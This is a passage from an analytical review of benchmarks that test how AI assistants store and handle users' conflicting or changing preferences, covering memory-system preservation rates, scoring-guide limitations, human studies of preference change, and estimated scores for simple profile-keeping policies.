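In a second track, a memory system has to build the record itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each user's memories into about 65 conversations spread over 10 to 18 months, some of them on unrelated subjects. Four memory systems processed the conversations, and Yang and colleagues checked how often the retrieved record still contained the whole conflict:

| Memory system | Whole conflict preserved |
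|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

Preserving the whole conflict means keeping both sides and what connects them, whether that is the situation in which each preference holds, the order of the phases, or the source of each claim. For example, Andre, a plant supervisor, tried a shared exercise app and then a log on the fridge before he settled on walking alone without tracking anything. Letta kept the full sequence, A-Mem and MemOS kept part of it, and Mem0's record did not show the conflict.

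Losing an isolated fact usually makes advice less personal. If an assistant forgets that Riley likes pop music, it may suggest a dull piece. Losing the connection between facts does more harm, because the remaining preference looks settled. "Prefers to walk alone" is true of Andre today. If the memory system keeps only that, the model can follow it faithfully with no sign that he has changed his approach before, and so no reason to ask about it.

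When the whole conflict survived, the models perceived and explained it about equally well with every memory system. When only part survived, the scores for perceiving and explaining it both fell, even though the judges graded only the part that was still visible. When nothing survived, the judges left these two scores blank instead of giving zeros. A system that erases conflicts can therefore look better on response quality than it should, so its scores are meaningful only alongside the preservation rates.

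### Fixed rules and a two-stage policy

A simpler approach is to settle every conflict by rule. Yang and colleagues tried one such rule on each type:

- The newest-value rule, applied to oscillation, treats the current phase as permanent, so it may recommend the budgeting method that Ethan is about to abandon.
- A majority vote, applied to context conflicts, counts how many memories support each value. The vote was tied in 28.0% of cases, and in 71.5% the margin was at most one memory. The count also depends on which situations happened to come up in conversation, which says little about the current one.
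- A fixed order of trust, applied to source conflicts, always prefers one kind of source. It cannot allow for an official record that belongs to another patient.

TANGLE also tested three cautious policies on all 541 cases. One always asks for more information before giving advice, and another always gives conditional advice. The third turns cautious when it finds opposing words in the memories. It detected only 18.1% of the conflicts, because people rarely describe a change of habit in words that contradict what they said months earlier.

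A model that always asks a clarifying question gives the user no immediate help. Always giving conditional advice suits Greg, the firefighter who drinks only when he is off duty the next day, but is less useful to Amina, who needs a document from her bank. TANGLE warns against reading its results as a general ranking of policies, because its scoring guide rewards questions and conditional advice.

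Their own method, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, uses the same model twice. With M for the visible memories and q for the request:

(z, a) = decide(M, q)

r = write(M, q, z, a)

In the first step, the model writes a short note z on what is uncertain and chooses an action a. It can commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask the user, recommend verification, put off the decision, or propose a trial that is easy to undo. Its instructions are to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies and to be more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences. In the second step, it writes the response r.

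The method improved the confidence scores of all three models that used it. Claude Sonnet 5 also covered more of what mattered to the decision, and GPT-4o asked better questions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less than before, which left its total almost unchanged.

The models' choice of actions helps explain the difference. Without being told the type of conflict, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed trials in 68% of oscillations, gave conditional advice in 52% of context conflicts and recommended verification in 74% of source conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to an answer in 37% of oscillations and 40% of source conflicts.

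Part of the improvement may come from the menu of actions, which closely resembles the behavior that the judges reward. GPT-5.4 was the only judge in this comparison, and the models received the curated memories. The method cannot recover a conflict that a memory system has already erased.

### MemConflict: conflicts with a short answer

The obvious contrast is a benchmark from May 2026 in which every conflict has a solution. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, simulated four years in the lives of 12 users and wrote about 124 questions for each. The construction guarantees one valid answer per question, in one of three ways:

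- In a dynamic conflict, the user's situation changes, for example when they move house, and the newest value is correct.
- In a static conflict, a later remark contradicts a fixed fact such as a birthplace. The benchmark defines the later remark as false.
- In a conditional conflict, two preferences hold under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The question names one drink and asks when the user prefers it.

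The table gives the share of correct answers, and the average weights the three types equally. The last column gives the share of static conflicts in which the system detected a contradiction in the record.

| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average | Recognized contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 55.4% | 23.6% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 48.7% | 20.3% |
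| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% | 44.5% | 25.0% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 6.9% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 28.2% | 20.8% |

LangMem was best at following changes in preferences but worst at retaining the conditions under which they apply. Tao and colleagues suggest that its strong updating does not preserve the link between a preference and its condition. Memobase often answered correctly about fixed facts but seldom recognized that anything contradicted them, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a system has noticed a conflict.

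The answer key for static conflicts is debatable. A user who gives one birthplace in March and another in June may be correcting a mistake, possibly the assistant's own. MemConflict treats the earlier value as right because the program assigned it. In a real conversation, it would be natural to ask the user which birthplace is right, but MemConflict would not count a question as a correct answer.

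MemOS has the best average on MemConflict, with which it shares an author, but preserved the fewest whole conflicts in TANGLE. The two benchmarks use different conversations, so the comparison is loose. Still, they test different things. A system can use a single stored entry to answer a question about when the user drinks milk, whereas a TANGLE case requires both sides of the conflict at once.

### How reliable the scores are

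The two judges' total scores correlated at 0.838 over 2,705 responses, which supports the ranking of models and conflict types. The judges can still differ widely on a single response, as in Riley's case.

Yang and colleagues also had two people score the same 556 records. They gave exactly the same score 59.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time. The second figure overstates their agreement, because two people picking scores from 0 to 4 at random would be within one point 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed least on source conflicts.

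This check shows that people can apply the scoring guide fairly consistently. But the paper does not report how closely the model judges agree with people, so both models could share a bias, such as one toward long explanations.

### A benchmark without easy cases

TANGLE has no control cases in which the memories conflict but the request resolves the conflict, as requests in CUPID do by naming the context. Caution is therefore always right, so a model that hedged and asked questions about everything would never lose marks for it, and the scores would not distinguish it from a model that had recognized a real conflict. The two-stage policy has the same problem, because its option to commit to an answer is never the intended choice.

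Controls would be easy to add. For example, Greg's memories could be paired with a second request in which he mentions that he is off duty tomorrow, which resolves the conflict. If a model withholds a firm answer in a fraction h of unresolved cases and a fraction f of resolved ones, then h − f measures how well it distinguishes the two. A model that always hedges would score zero. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) is closer to this design than TANGLE is, because its systems have to learn how reliable each source is and abstain only when the evidence is insufficient.

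To score well in TANGLE, a model has to use the memories rather than hedge vaguely. Suppose a model tells Avery only that the answer depends on the situation. Under the scoring guide, this response would probably get 2 for perceiving the conflict and 1 for confidence. It would probably get 4 for faithfulness, since it makes no claims about Avery that could be false. The total of 7 would be less than half the average for context conflicts.

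The guide also underrates short, useful responses. A one-sentence response telling Amina to get a written statement from her bank would lose most of the marks for perceiving and explaining the conflict, because it would not describe who had told her what. Full marks require a long response, and the guide doesn't penalize length.

Some of TANGLE's cases are also less open than the benchmark's aim suggests. Greg asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster across the whole year. His memories already contain the complete rule, so a model can advise him without asking a question. Yet a response that stated the rule perfectly but asked nothing would score at most 16 out of 20. Similarly, Chen asks how to talk to his family about school stress at dinner, and his memories already show how he speaks at home. The models' low scores for asking questions are therefore partly due to a scoring guide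 that rewards a question even when good advice does not need one.

### How many questions users accept

By the rule given earlier for when an assistant should ask, TANGLE sets the penalty for asking at zero. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, give it a price. Their benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated phone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The history shows which restaurant that is, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Two measures cover the agent's questions:

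Recall = necessary details obtained by asking / all details that only the user knows

Precision = necessary details obtained by asking / all details requested

An agent that asked which restaurant and what time would score 50% on both, because it would get only one of the two details it needed and one of its two questions would be unnecessary.

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents tested, obtained only about 44% of the details it had to ask for. When Ning and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up ambiguities before starting, its recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its rate of fully successful tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were unnecessary. TANGLE's scores would reflect the improvement but not the unnecessary requests.

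People seem to tolerate a few good questions. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), half of the 180 participants answered two multiple-choice questions before they received advice on matters such as renting an apartment. This group rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% found them an extra effort. They were also slightly more satisfied with the assistant than the other half (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7). In an older study of product search, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered a median of seven questions per product, and about half said they would answer six to ten.

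Both results come from favorable conditions, since the participants were in a study and researchers had selected the newer experiment's questions for quality. Neither result shows how people would feel about being asked a question before every lunch suggestion.

Answering questions also made participants more likely to accept faulty responses. Two of the three responses each participant saw broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by recommending a lock that would arrive a week too late. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were most likely to accept an error in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part feel settled. However, the advice also matched the participants' choices more closely, and the experiment cannot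 separate the two explanations. TANGLE could not detect this effect because each case ends with the model's first response, with no reply from the user.

How much a user wants to be asked can also vary by context. Someone may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve every message to family, and may become stricter after it sends something too early. *Why Bother Me Again?* tracks 14 preferences of this kind, including how the assistant should request missing information, for four users based on television characters. In 18 of the 56 user-preference pairs, the user wants different things at work and in private life.

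## How much real people's preferences vary, compared with simulated users

Anyone who writes a simulated user has to decide how often that user's preferences change, and by how much. Li and colleagues list ten benchmarks in a table and mark only their own, HorizonBench, as basing these numbers on measurements of real people, which come from their own study.

### Thirteen weeks of ratings

The study followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as taking risks or planning ahead. In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and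 rated the six preferences again. The dataset has 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues analyzed 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, for example from 2 (dislike) to 5 (mild liking). By this definition, 17.5% of the events changed preferences, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. HorizonBench's 15% chance of a change after each life event is based on this figure, which depends heavily on the threshold:

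| Minimum move | Events in which two to five ratings moved that far | Average move of those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

Small changes were therefore common and large ones fairly rare. The definition excludes events after which only one rating changed or all six did, so the share of events followed by at least one large change must be at least as high as the table suggests.

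It is less clear that the events caused the changes. People often answer the same question differently on two occasions for no lasting reason. If each rating had a 13% chance of changing by three points or more for reasons unrelated to the event, and the six ratings changed independently, about 18% of events would meet the definition by chance. A comparison with periods without an event would help settle this. Li and colleagues do not report one, but their data would allow it, because participants also rated preferences linked to events they later canceled or postponed.

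The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were under 40, about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, and 80% were single. They had planned the experiences studied, whereas HorizonBench's simulated users go through fires, breakups and promotions. A rate measured around planned experiences may not hold for events like these.

### Stability and forecasts

The study's data could also show how stable preferences are when nothing in particular happens. If everyone answered every item, the 52 recurring preferences would account for about 58,000 ratings, or 70% of the total. But the published analysis uses only the ratings linked to events and gives no stability figures for the other preferences. It also doesn't report how many of the large changes lasted. In HorizonBench, a superseded preference keeps its new value until another event changes it, so a real preference that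 moved three points and then moved back would be a poor model for it.

At each survey except the last, participants predicted how they would rate every recurring preference at each later survey, making 21 forecasts per preference and up to about 175,000 in total. Li and colleagues explain how these forecasts could be used to test for projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's current tastes more than they will. If participants had this bias, their forecasts would change less over time than their later ratings did. The paper does not report how accurate the forecasts were.

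*Failures in Forecasting* describes an experiment that provides further evidence of the bias. Tired workers were less willing to continue a task than fresh ones. Other people who did the same task predicted the workers' willingness accurately when both were equally tired, but fresh predictors overestimated the willingness of tired workers, and tired predictors underestimated that of fresh workers. Workers also mispredicted their own future willingness. The experiment concerns effort over a short period, so it provides little evidence about taste in food or music. But it suggests that a statement such as "I want a workout every evening" may partly reflect how the user felt at the time, which a memory system usually doesn't record.

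### Preferences that people form as they answer

Older psychology research gives reasons to expect such variation. Li and colleagues cite Paul Slovic's 1995 article on the construction of preference, among other work, for the view that people partly construct their preferences in context. If so, a survey or a chatbot's question can help form the preference it asks about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a review of how preferences change, adds that making a choice can itself alter a preference, most often when the preference was weak or uncertain. William Fleeson made a related argument about personality in 2001. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the view that a trait is a distribution of states, so an extravert is outgoing more often than other people but can still be quiet on a given afternoon.

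### How much of the variation is between people

Psychologists measure the balance between stable differences and shifting behavior with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suppose Ana and Ben rate how much they want company at dinner, from 1 to 7. Ana answers 7 on Saturday and 3 on Monday, while Ben answers 5 and 1. Their averages are 5 and 3, each one point from the overall average of 4, so the variance between them is 1² = 1. Every rating is two points from that person's own average, so the variance within each person is 2² = 4. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so stable differences between Ana and Ben account for a fifth of the variation. If Ana always answered 5 and Ben always answered 3, the ICC would be 1.

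Harry and colleagues calculated ICCs for 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts per user, each from a different community. They scored each post, with GPT-4o's help, on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. The average ICC was 0.27, which would mean that 73% of the variation was within people. They report that Fleeson's studies typically found ICCs between 0.20 and 0.40.

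The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because three posts are too few for a simple estimate. Even if users do not differ from each other at all, their three-post averages will have a variance equal to a third of the variance within a person, so an uncorrected ICC will be (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.25. None of the 26 dimensions had an ICC below 0.25, and few were far above it. Harry and colleagues had warned that their figure was likely to be an upper bound. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, later corrected for this bias on the five main personality traits and obtained an average ICC of 0.013.

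Reddit users may have stable personalities despite the ICC of 0.013, because the calculation counts measurement error as variation within a person, and there was probably a lot of it. Harry and colleagues scored every post using both word lists and a language model, and the two scores for the same dimension had an average correlation of only 0.06. Some of the variation follows the context. For example, posts in a personal finance community scored higher on security and achievement, as the researchers had predicted. But the data cannot show how much of the remaining variation is a real change in the person.

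The way people express themselves can also vary while their preferences stay the same. Someone may sound anxious in a post about depression and ambitious in one about money, yet want the same blunt advice in both. The Reddit results are evidence that one conversation is a poor basis for a personality profile, but much weaker evidence about how often a user's taste in restaurants or preferred style of answer changes.

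### Simulating people with a fixed persona

Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models reproduce such shifts. They sorted the posts into six psychological types, such as distressed and vulnerable or driven and assertive. They told GPT-4o and two smaller models, all from 2024, to answer 127 questions as a person of each type. Adding any profile changed the answers, but the answers did not differ significantly between types. They describe this as a failure to adapt to users, but their prompts asked the models to play the person rather than reply to one. The test is therefore more relevant to simulated users than to assistants. The difference between types narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and the measure compared overall meaning, so it could have missed differences in tone.

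Harry and Feng used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to simulate the Reddit users. One version received a fixed description of the person, and a second also received the name of the community. A third received a temporary state that suited both the person and the community, such as withdrawn and calm.

| Source of the ratings | Average ICC | Correlation with the person's own pattern |
|---|---|---|
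| Real posts | 0.013 | – |
| Fixed persona | 0.909 | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona and community name | 0.799 | 0.025 |
| State chosen for the context | 0.285 | 0.004 |

With a fixed persona, the simulated people were almost the same everywhere. The size of the gap between real and simulated people is hard to interpret, because the real scores came from noisy analysis of posts, while the model gave the simulated ones directly as ratings. Noise lowers the real ICC much more than the simulated ones. The third version's average also hides large errors, since that version came close to the real ICC only on extraversion.

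The last column measures how well a simulation matches each person's own pattern of responses across contexts, which an ICC does not measure. If Ben wanted company on Mondays instead of Saturdays, his two ratings would swap and the ICC would still be 0.2, but he would now respond to the week in the opposite way from Ana. Harry and Feng remove each person's average, each context's average and the responses typical of that kind of person, then check whether the simulation matches what remains. No version matched it to a useful degree. The test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04, so it does not show which design is best.

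They also prove that a fixed persona cannot match this remainder under certain assumptions. A simulated response depends only on the persona π, the situation X and random noise η. After removing the averages, what is left has the form:

R = g(π, X) + η

R cannot be correlated with how a person differs from others of the same type unless the persona or the choice of situation contains information about those differences. A larger model does not help if that information is missing from its input. A longer persona helps only if it includes the information, for example as a record of how the person behaved in several contexts.

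CUPID's personas give a separate preference for each context factor, so the proof does not rule out simulated users with contextual preferences. It does mean that someone has to specify how preferences differ between contexts. In CUPID, a language model invented those differences, with no real researcher to compare them with.

A second experiment suggests that such simulations can be fragile. Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States who had rated advertisements for a clinical trial. In the survey, both trusting and distrustful people responded less favorably to an advertisement about blood pressure, relative to one about contributing to science, than people whose trust in the healthcare system was neutral. The fixed personas matched the direction of five of the six published effects. After the researchers added one neutral sentence that named the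 advertisement's theme, the personas matched none.

### What the generators leave out

The simulated users in these benchmarks change their preferences in more orderly ways than the people in the 13-week study. In HorizonBench, a user's preferences stay the same until an event changes several at once, each with a written reason. Every later call to the language model includes the user's record, which keeps the user consistent over six months. PersonaMem's users also have written reasons for their changes, and in TANGLE even the users who keep reversing themselves follow a pattern the designers planned.

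In the human ratings, large changes followed 17.5% of events, a rate that HorizonBench roughly reproduces. But HorizonBench has no counterpart to the much more common shifts of one or two points. For many requests this omission is harmless, because someone whose liking for Thai food falls from 7 to 6 will still enjoy a Thai restaurant. It matters more when a preference is weak. A user near the middle of the scale may want company one week and not the next, even if nothing has happened in between. A generator that requires a reason for every change will rarely produce such a user.

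Annotators judged that the conversation flowed realistically in 99.7% of their ratings of HorizonBench questions. This is good evidence that the conversations read naturally, but such checks of realism do not test whether simulated users' preferences vary as much as real people's.

### What real conversations add

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,500 real dialogues of 6 to 249 turns, selected from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted possible memories about each user, and two annotators checked them. The researchers argue that generated dialogues are more alike than real ones and state personal information too plainly. Their sample is not typical either, because they kept only users who had implied at least one preference.

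Real users also play characters in stories. If a middle-aged professional once played a student, the assistant should not put the student's details in a draft of the user's résumé. AlpsBench tests whether models keep a user's real details separate from those of a character. GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model, succeeded 26% of the time when given the dialogue. All seven memory systems built on it did worse, and the best scored 22.4%. A memory system can store "is a student" without the story around it, so the assistant gets a false fact about the user that looks like any other entry.

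When a benchmark uses real conversations, its reference answers are uncertain. The two annotators' lists of memories agreed with an F1 of 0.763, so if each had listed ten memories for a user, they would have shared between seven and eight. They resolved their disagreements in a further round, but a second pair might have resolved them differently. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.674 on the same task, which is closer to the annotators' agreement than to a perfect score. The comparison is loose, though, and the model had an advantage because it had proposed the candidate memories and also served as the judge.

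Even AlpsBench relies on generated text to test changes in preference. GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues for the updating task, with instructions to keep, add or modify a particular memory, and people then checked the results. The original conversations could not supply the correct answers because they do not record when a user's preference changed or whether a new request was a change of mind or an exception.

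The 13-week study, by contrast, collected repeated ratings from the same people but no conversations with an assistant. Researchers could collect both by regularly surveying people while they use an assistant. The answer key would then come from the users themselves, although it would still be uncertain for anyone whose rating changes between surveys.

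## What a model that keeps one profile per user would score

No published study seems to have run the same memory policy through all eight benchmarks, but their scoring rules are detailed enough to estimate what a simple policy would score. The estimates in this section have not been tested. They assume an assistant that extracts, retrieves and applies preferences without error, so only the choice of what to keep affects its score.

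### One user and three policies

Marta, an invented user, has talked to an assistant for a year. She mentioned cooking meat in nine conversations up to May. In June she became a vegetarian, and she has mentioned this three times since. She likes lively restaurants with her friends (six conversations) and quiet ones with her father (four, including the most recent). She has started and stopped running three times. She was running during the period of eight conversations and had stopped by the time of three others, including one last week.

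The first policy keeps only the newest value for each preference, and the second keeps only the most frequent one. The third keeps every value with its context and date. If a request doesn't make clear which value applies, an assistant using the third policy asks a question or gives a conditional answer. Otherwise it uses one value.

| Matter | Newest value | Most frequent value | All values |
|---|---|---|---|
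| Diet | Vegetarian | Eats meat | Vegetarian since June, ate meat before |
| Restaurants | Quiet | Lively | Lively with friends, quiet with her father |
| Running | Doesn't run | Runs | Three attempts, with their dates |

If Marta asks for a dinner recipe, the newest value is right, while the most frequent one would put meat in the dish. If she asks where to take her friends on Saturday, only the most frequent value is right. If she asks where to book for Saturday without saying who is coming, either value could be right by luck. The third policy lets the assistant ask her or suggest one restaurant of each kind. If she asks for help with a running routine, the first policy leads to a plan for someone who doesn't run, and the second to a plan for someone who runs regularly. Only the third profile shows that she has started and stopped three times.

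The first two policies depend on how the system divides a user's preferences into matters. If "restaurants with my father" and "restaurants with friends" were separate matters, the newest value of each would be correct, and the first policy would do as well on restaurants as the third. The estimates assume that all of Marta's restaurant preferences belong to one matter.

### Estimated results

| Benchmark | What the answer key assumes | Newest value | Most frequent value | All values |
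|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Whatever the user did was right | Loses when the user acts differently | Loses when the user acts differently | Gains if the input reveals the context |
| PrefEval, main task | One stated preference still holds | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks |
| PrefEval, contradiction | The later statement holds | Full marks | Half, because of ties | Full marks, unless it only asks |
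| PersonaMem | One value holds at each date | Loses on how preferences evolved | Also loses if the old value is more common | Full marks |
| CUPID | One value holds in each context | At least 504 of 756 | About 504 of 756 | 756 of 756 |
| HorizonBench | One value holds now, stated or not | Misses unstated changes | Misses those and some stated ones | Misses unstated changes unless it infers them |
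| BenchPreS, PairPref | One value holds but may not apply | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| TANGLE | No single value is right | 4 or 5 of 20 | 4 or 5 of 20 at most | Up to 20 of 20 |

No real model scores close to these full marks, because it will also fail to find some preferences, misread them or fail to apply them. The table isolates one source of error, so the differences between its columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

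### CUPID: at least 504 of 756

CUPID is about context, yet a policy that ignores context does well on it. The newest-value policy gets all 252 consistent instances right, because the history contains only one preference on the matter. It also gets all 252 changing instances right, because the later preference is the correct one. In a contrastive instance, it fails whenever the last relevant conversation was about the other collaborator. If it gets s of the contrastive instances right, then:

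Score = (252 + 252 + s) / 756

With s = 0, the score is 504/756, or 66.7%. But s can be higher, because Kim and colleagues' definition of a contrastive instance does not fix the order of the conversations. If the program places them at random, as described, the last one concerns the right collaborator about a fifth of the time, so s is about 50 and the score is about 73%.

The most-frequent policy gets the 252 consistent instances right. In the other 504, each of the two values appears in two conversations, so there is no majority to follow. If the policy breaks ties at random, it gets half of these right on average, for an expected total of 252 + 252 = 504. The third policy gets all 756 right because every request names the context.

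These figures treat each instance as right or wrong, while CUPID reports an average F1. Two opposite preferences may share a checklist item, which would raise the single-value scores a little. Even so, 67 to 73 is well above the 55.8 scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models from 2024 and early 2025. The failure is even harder to see in the generation task because its scale starts at 1. A policy that earned 10 on two types of instance and 1 on the third would average 7.0, close to the best model's 7.68.

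The real models did not follow this policy. A model that did would score 100 on consistent instances and about 20 on contrastive ones, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.6 and 54.1. Claude's errors must therefore have come mostly from something other than applying the latest preference to every collaborator.

Each contrastive history already contains two conversations about Dr. Chen and two about Dr. Park, but the benchmark has a question about only one of the doctors. Adding a question about the other, and giving credit only when the model answers both correctly, would make the benchmark much more sensitive to flattening. Every single-value policy would then score zero on these instances, whatever the order of the conversations. *PairPref* already scores pairs of situations jointly.

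### PersonaMem and HorizonBench

On PersonaMem, the result for the newest-value policy depends on whether it stores the reason for a change along with the new value:

| Question type | Share of questions | Newest value alone | Newest value with its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preference | 28% | Passes | Passes |
| New ideas | 22% | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |
| Full evolution | 12% | Fails | Fails |
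| Aligned recommendations | 11% | Passes | Passes |
| Reasons for change | 10% | Fails | Passes |
| New scenarios | 9% | Fails | Passes |
| Shared facts | 7% | Passes | Passes |

A model that keeps one profile per user would correctly answer questions about facts the user has shared if it stores events separately from preferences. Its performance is less certain when a user asks for something they haven't tried, because a model that has deleted an old preference could suggest something the user gave up.

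A model that lacks the information for a question type can still guess some answers correctly, so it loses fewer points than that type's share of the benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model without any history got 64% of the evolution questions right. If the newest-value policy guessed as well, it would lose only about 4 points out of 100 for deleting every earlier preference. Without the reasons, it would lose about 15. In the shortest version of the benchmark, where evolution questions are twice as common, it would lose about 9 points for deleting the old values.

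The most-frequent policy does worse when users mention the old preference more than the new one. Marta's profile would still list her as eating meat, and the assistant would answer incorrectly when asked about her latest diet or for a recommendation that fits it. PersonaMem therefore penalizes a single-value profile that fails to update, but the newest-value rule avoids this penalty without keeping a second value.

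HorizonBench states the one-value assumption formally. Li and colleagues define a user's state at any time as a list with one value for each of K preferences:

u = (v₁, v₂, …, vₖ)

The list stays the same until a life event changes some of its values, and the best reply depends on the history only through this list. A profile containing the correct current list would therefore get a full score, even without earlier values or contexts.

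The hard part is obtaining the list. In 109 of the 200 sampled questions about changed preferences, the life event was the only evidence of the change. A policy that keeps the newest stated value would still have the old one in those cases, so it would choose the wrong answer every time. If the sample is typical, the policy would get 45.5% of the changed preferences and all of the unchanged ones right, or about 68% overall. The best of the 25 models in the main test scored 52.8%.

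Li and colleagues also counted how often each value appears, and these counts imply higher scores. The new value is the more frequent one in 65.6% to 70.5% of the histories, depending on which model wrote them. By this count, the most-frequent policy would score about 80% overall, and the newest-value policy would score at least as much if users express the new value only after the event. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, because a value the user never expressed cannot be the more frequent one. They probably come from different samples or use different definitions of expressing a value, so 68% and 80% are best read as a rough range.

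The errors are more informative than the total scores. Under the newest-value policy, 100% of wrong answers would match the old value. For the real models, the average was 29.2%, close to the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly, so for the most part they were not faithfully applying what the user last said.

The third policy also keeps the event and its date, which helps only if the assistant infers the right new value from them.

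### Which benchmarks reward, miss or penalize flattening

A benchmark rewards flattening if a model that keeps a single value for a preference can outscore one that keeps both conflicting values. PrefEval's contradiction experiment and MemConflict both reward flattening, because they give no credit to an assistant that only asks which of two statements holds. LaMP's squared error can also reward predicting an average rating that the user never gave.

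PersonaMem and HorizonBench can also encourage flattening indirectly, because old values take up space in a memory and earn few marks or none.

Several benchmarks cannot detect flattening because all three policies would store the same profile. PrefEval's main task has only one preference per user. BenchPreS classes both LaMP and PrefEval as tests of applying preferences, not of withholding them. BenchPreS and PairPref do test withholding, but each preference in them has one constant value. Better retrieval would not separate the policies either. In PairPref, a filter that judged whether the preference was relevant to the request kept it in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. The model has to reason about the situation after it has the preference, and the storage policy does not affect that reasoning.

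A model that keeps one profile per user would lose marks on LaMP whether or not any preference had changed, so a low score does not show that the model reduced changing or conflicting preferences to a single value.

CUPID's contrastive instances, PersonaMem's questions about evolution and all of TANGLE penalize flattening. Suppose an assistant with the newest-value policy replies to Marta's request about running by suggesting swimming, since she no longer runs. Under TANGLE's scoring guide, the reply would earn 4 points for faithfulness to the record, perhaps 1 for perceiving the conflict, and none for explaining it, for calibrated confidence or for questions, which makes 4 or 5 out of 20. The penalty shrinks when a memory system has built the profile, because the judges leave the scores for perceiving and explaining the conflict blank if the conflict has disappeared from the profile. The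 same reply would then earn 4 of the remaining 12 points, or a third, up from about a quarter or less.

Yang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks on conflict encourage models to force contradictory memories into one answer. They compare TANGLE with seven others and mark none of them as accepting more than one valid response. The criticism is fair for requests that leave the matter open, but a benchmark can have one right answer per request without assuming one value per user. Every request in CUPID has a single right answer, but that answer depends on the collaborator, so a one-value profile still loses marks. The dispute is therefore only about whether an answer key should contain one value when neither the request nor the history settles which value applies.

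### The case for a single answer key

One argument for such a key is that an assistant has to act. If Marta wants a table for Saturday, the assistant has to choose a restaurant even though her tastes conflict. A benchmark that rewards reflection over decisions could produce assistants that consider users' preferences carefully but don't help them.

An assistant can act on one value and still keep the other, however. It could reserve a quiet restaurant that allows free cancellation, and mention a lively one in case she is going with friends. The argument is much stronger when the request shows which value applies. If Marta has said that her friends are coming, an assistant that answers "a quiet place if it's your father, a lively one if it's your friends" ignores what she just said. *PairPref* leaves answers like this out of its free-response scores, so an assistant that always hedged would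 have no scored pairs.

Another argument is that a person's latest statement should take priority. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) list greater control over how a model behaves among the benefits of personalization in *Personalisation within bounds*. Marta exercises that control when she says she is a vegetarian. An assistant that counted her nine earlier conversations about meat and suggested steak would be overruling her. This is a good reason to reject the most-frequent policy for her diet.

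The user's authority over her own preferences gives less support to the newest-value policy, because it extends only to what she was talking about. When she asked for somewhere quiet, she was planning dinner with her father and said nothing about her friends. Her authority can't justify HorizonBench's answer key either. In more than half of the sampled questions about changed preferences, the key departs from the user's last stated preference because of an event in their life.

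Running is a harder case because Marta's latest behavior conflicts with her latest request. She stopped running last week, and now she wants help with a routine. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan study a similar conflict on media platforms. Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, one that drives impulsive behavior and one that guides planning. A platform that relies only on data about what people do can keep them engaged for longer while leaving them worse off, even if it is meant to serve them well. By the same reasoning, the number of evenings Marta spent on the sofa is poor evidence that she wanted to spend them there.

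The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such conflicts in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In his example, an addict wants a drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain even when he takes the drug. Marta may likewise want to stay at home and wish that she wanted to run. The profile "doesn't run" records the desire she acted on, which may not be the one she endorses.

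An assistant cannot determine from Frankfurt's distinction which desire to serve. Marta might endorse running, or she might keep starting because her friends run and feel relieved each time she stops. Her history fits both explanations, so the assistant has reason to keep her attempts on record and ask her about them. It should not assume that the more virtuous desire is always the real one.

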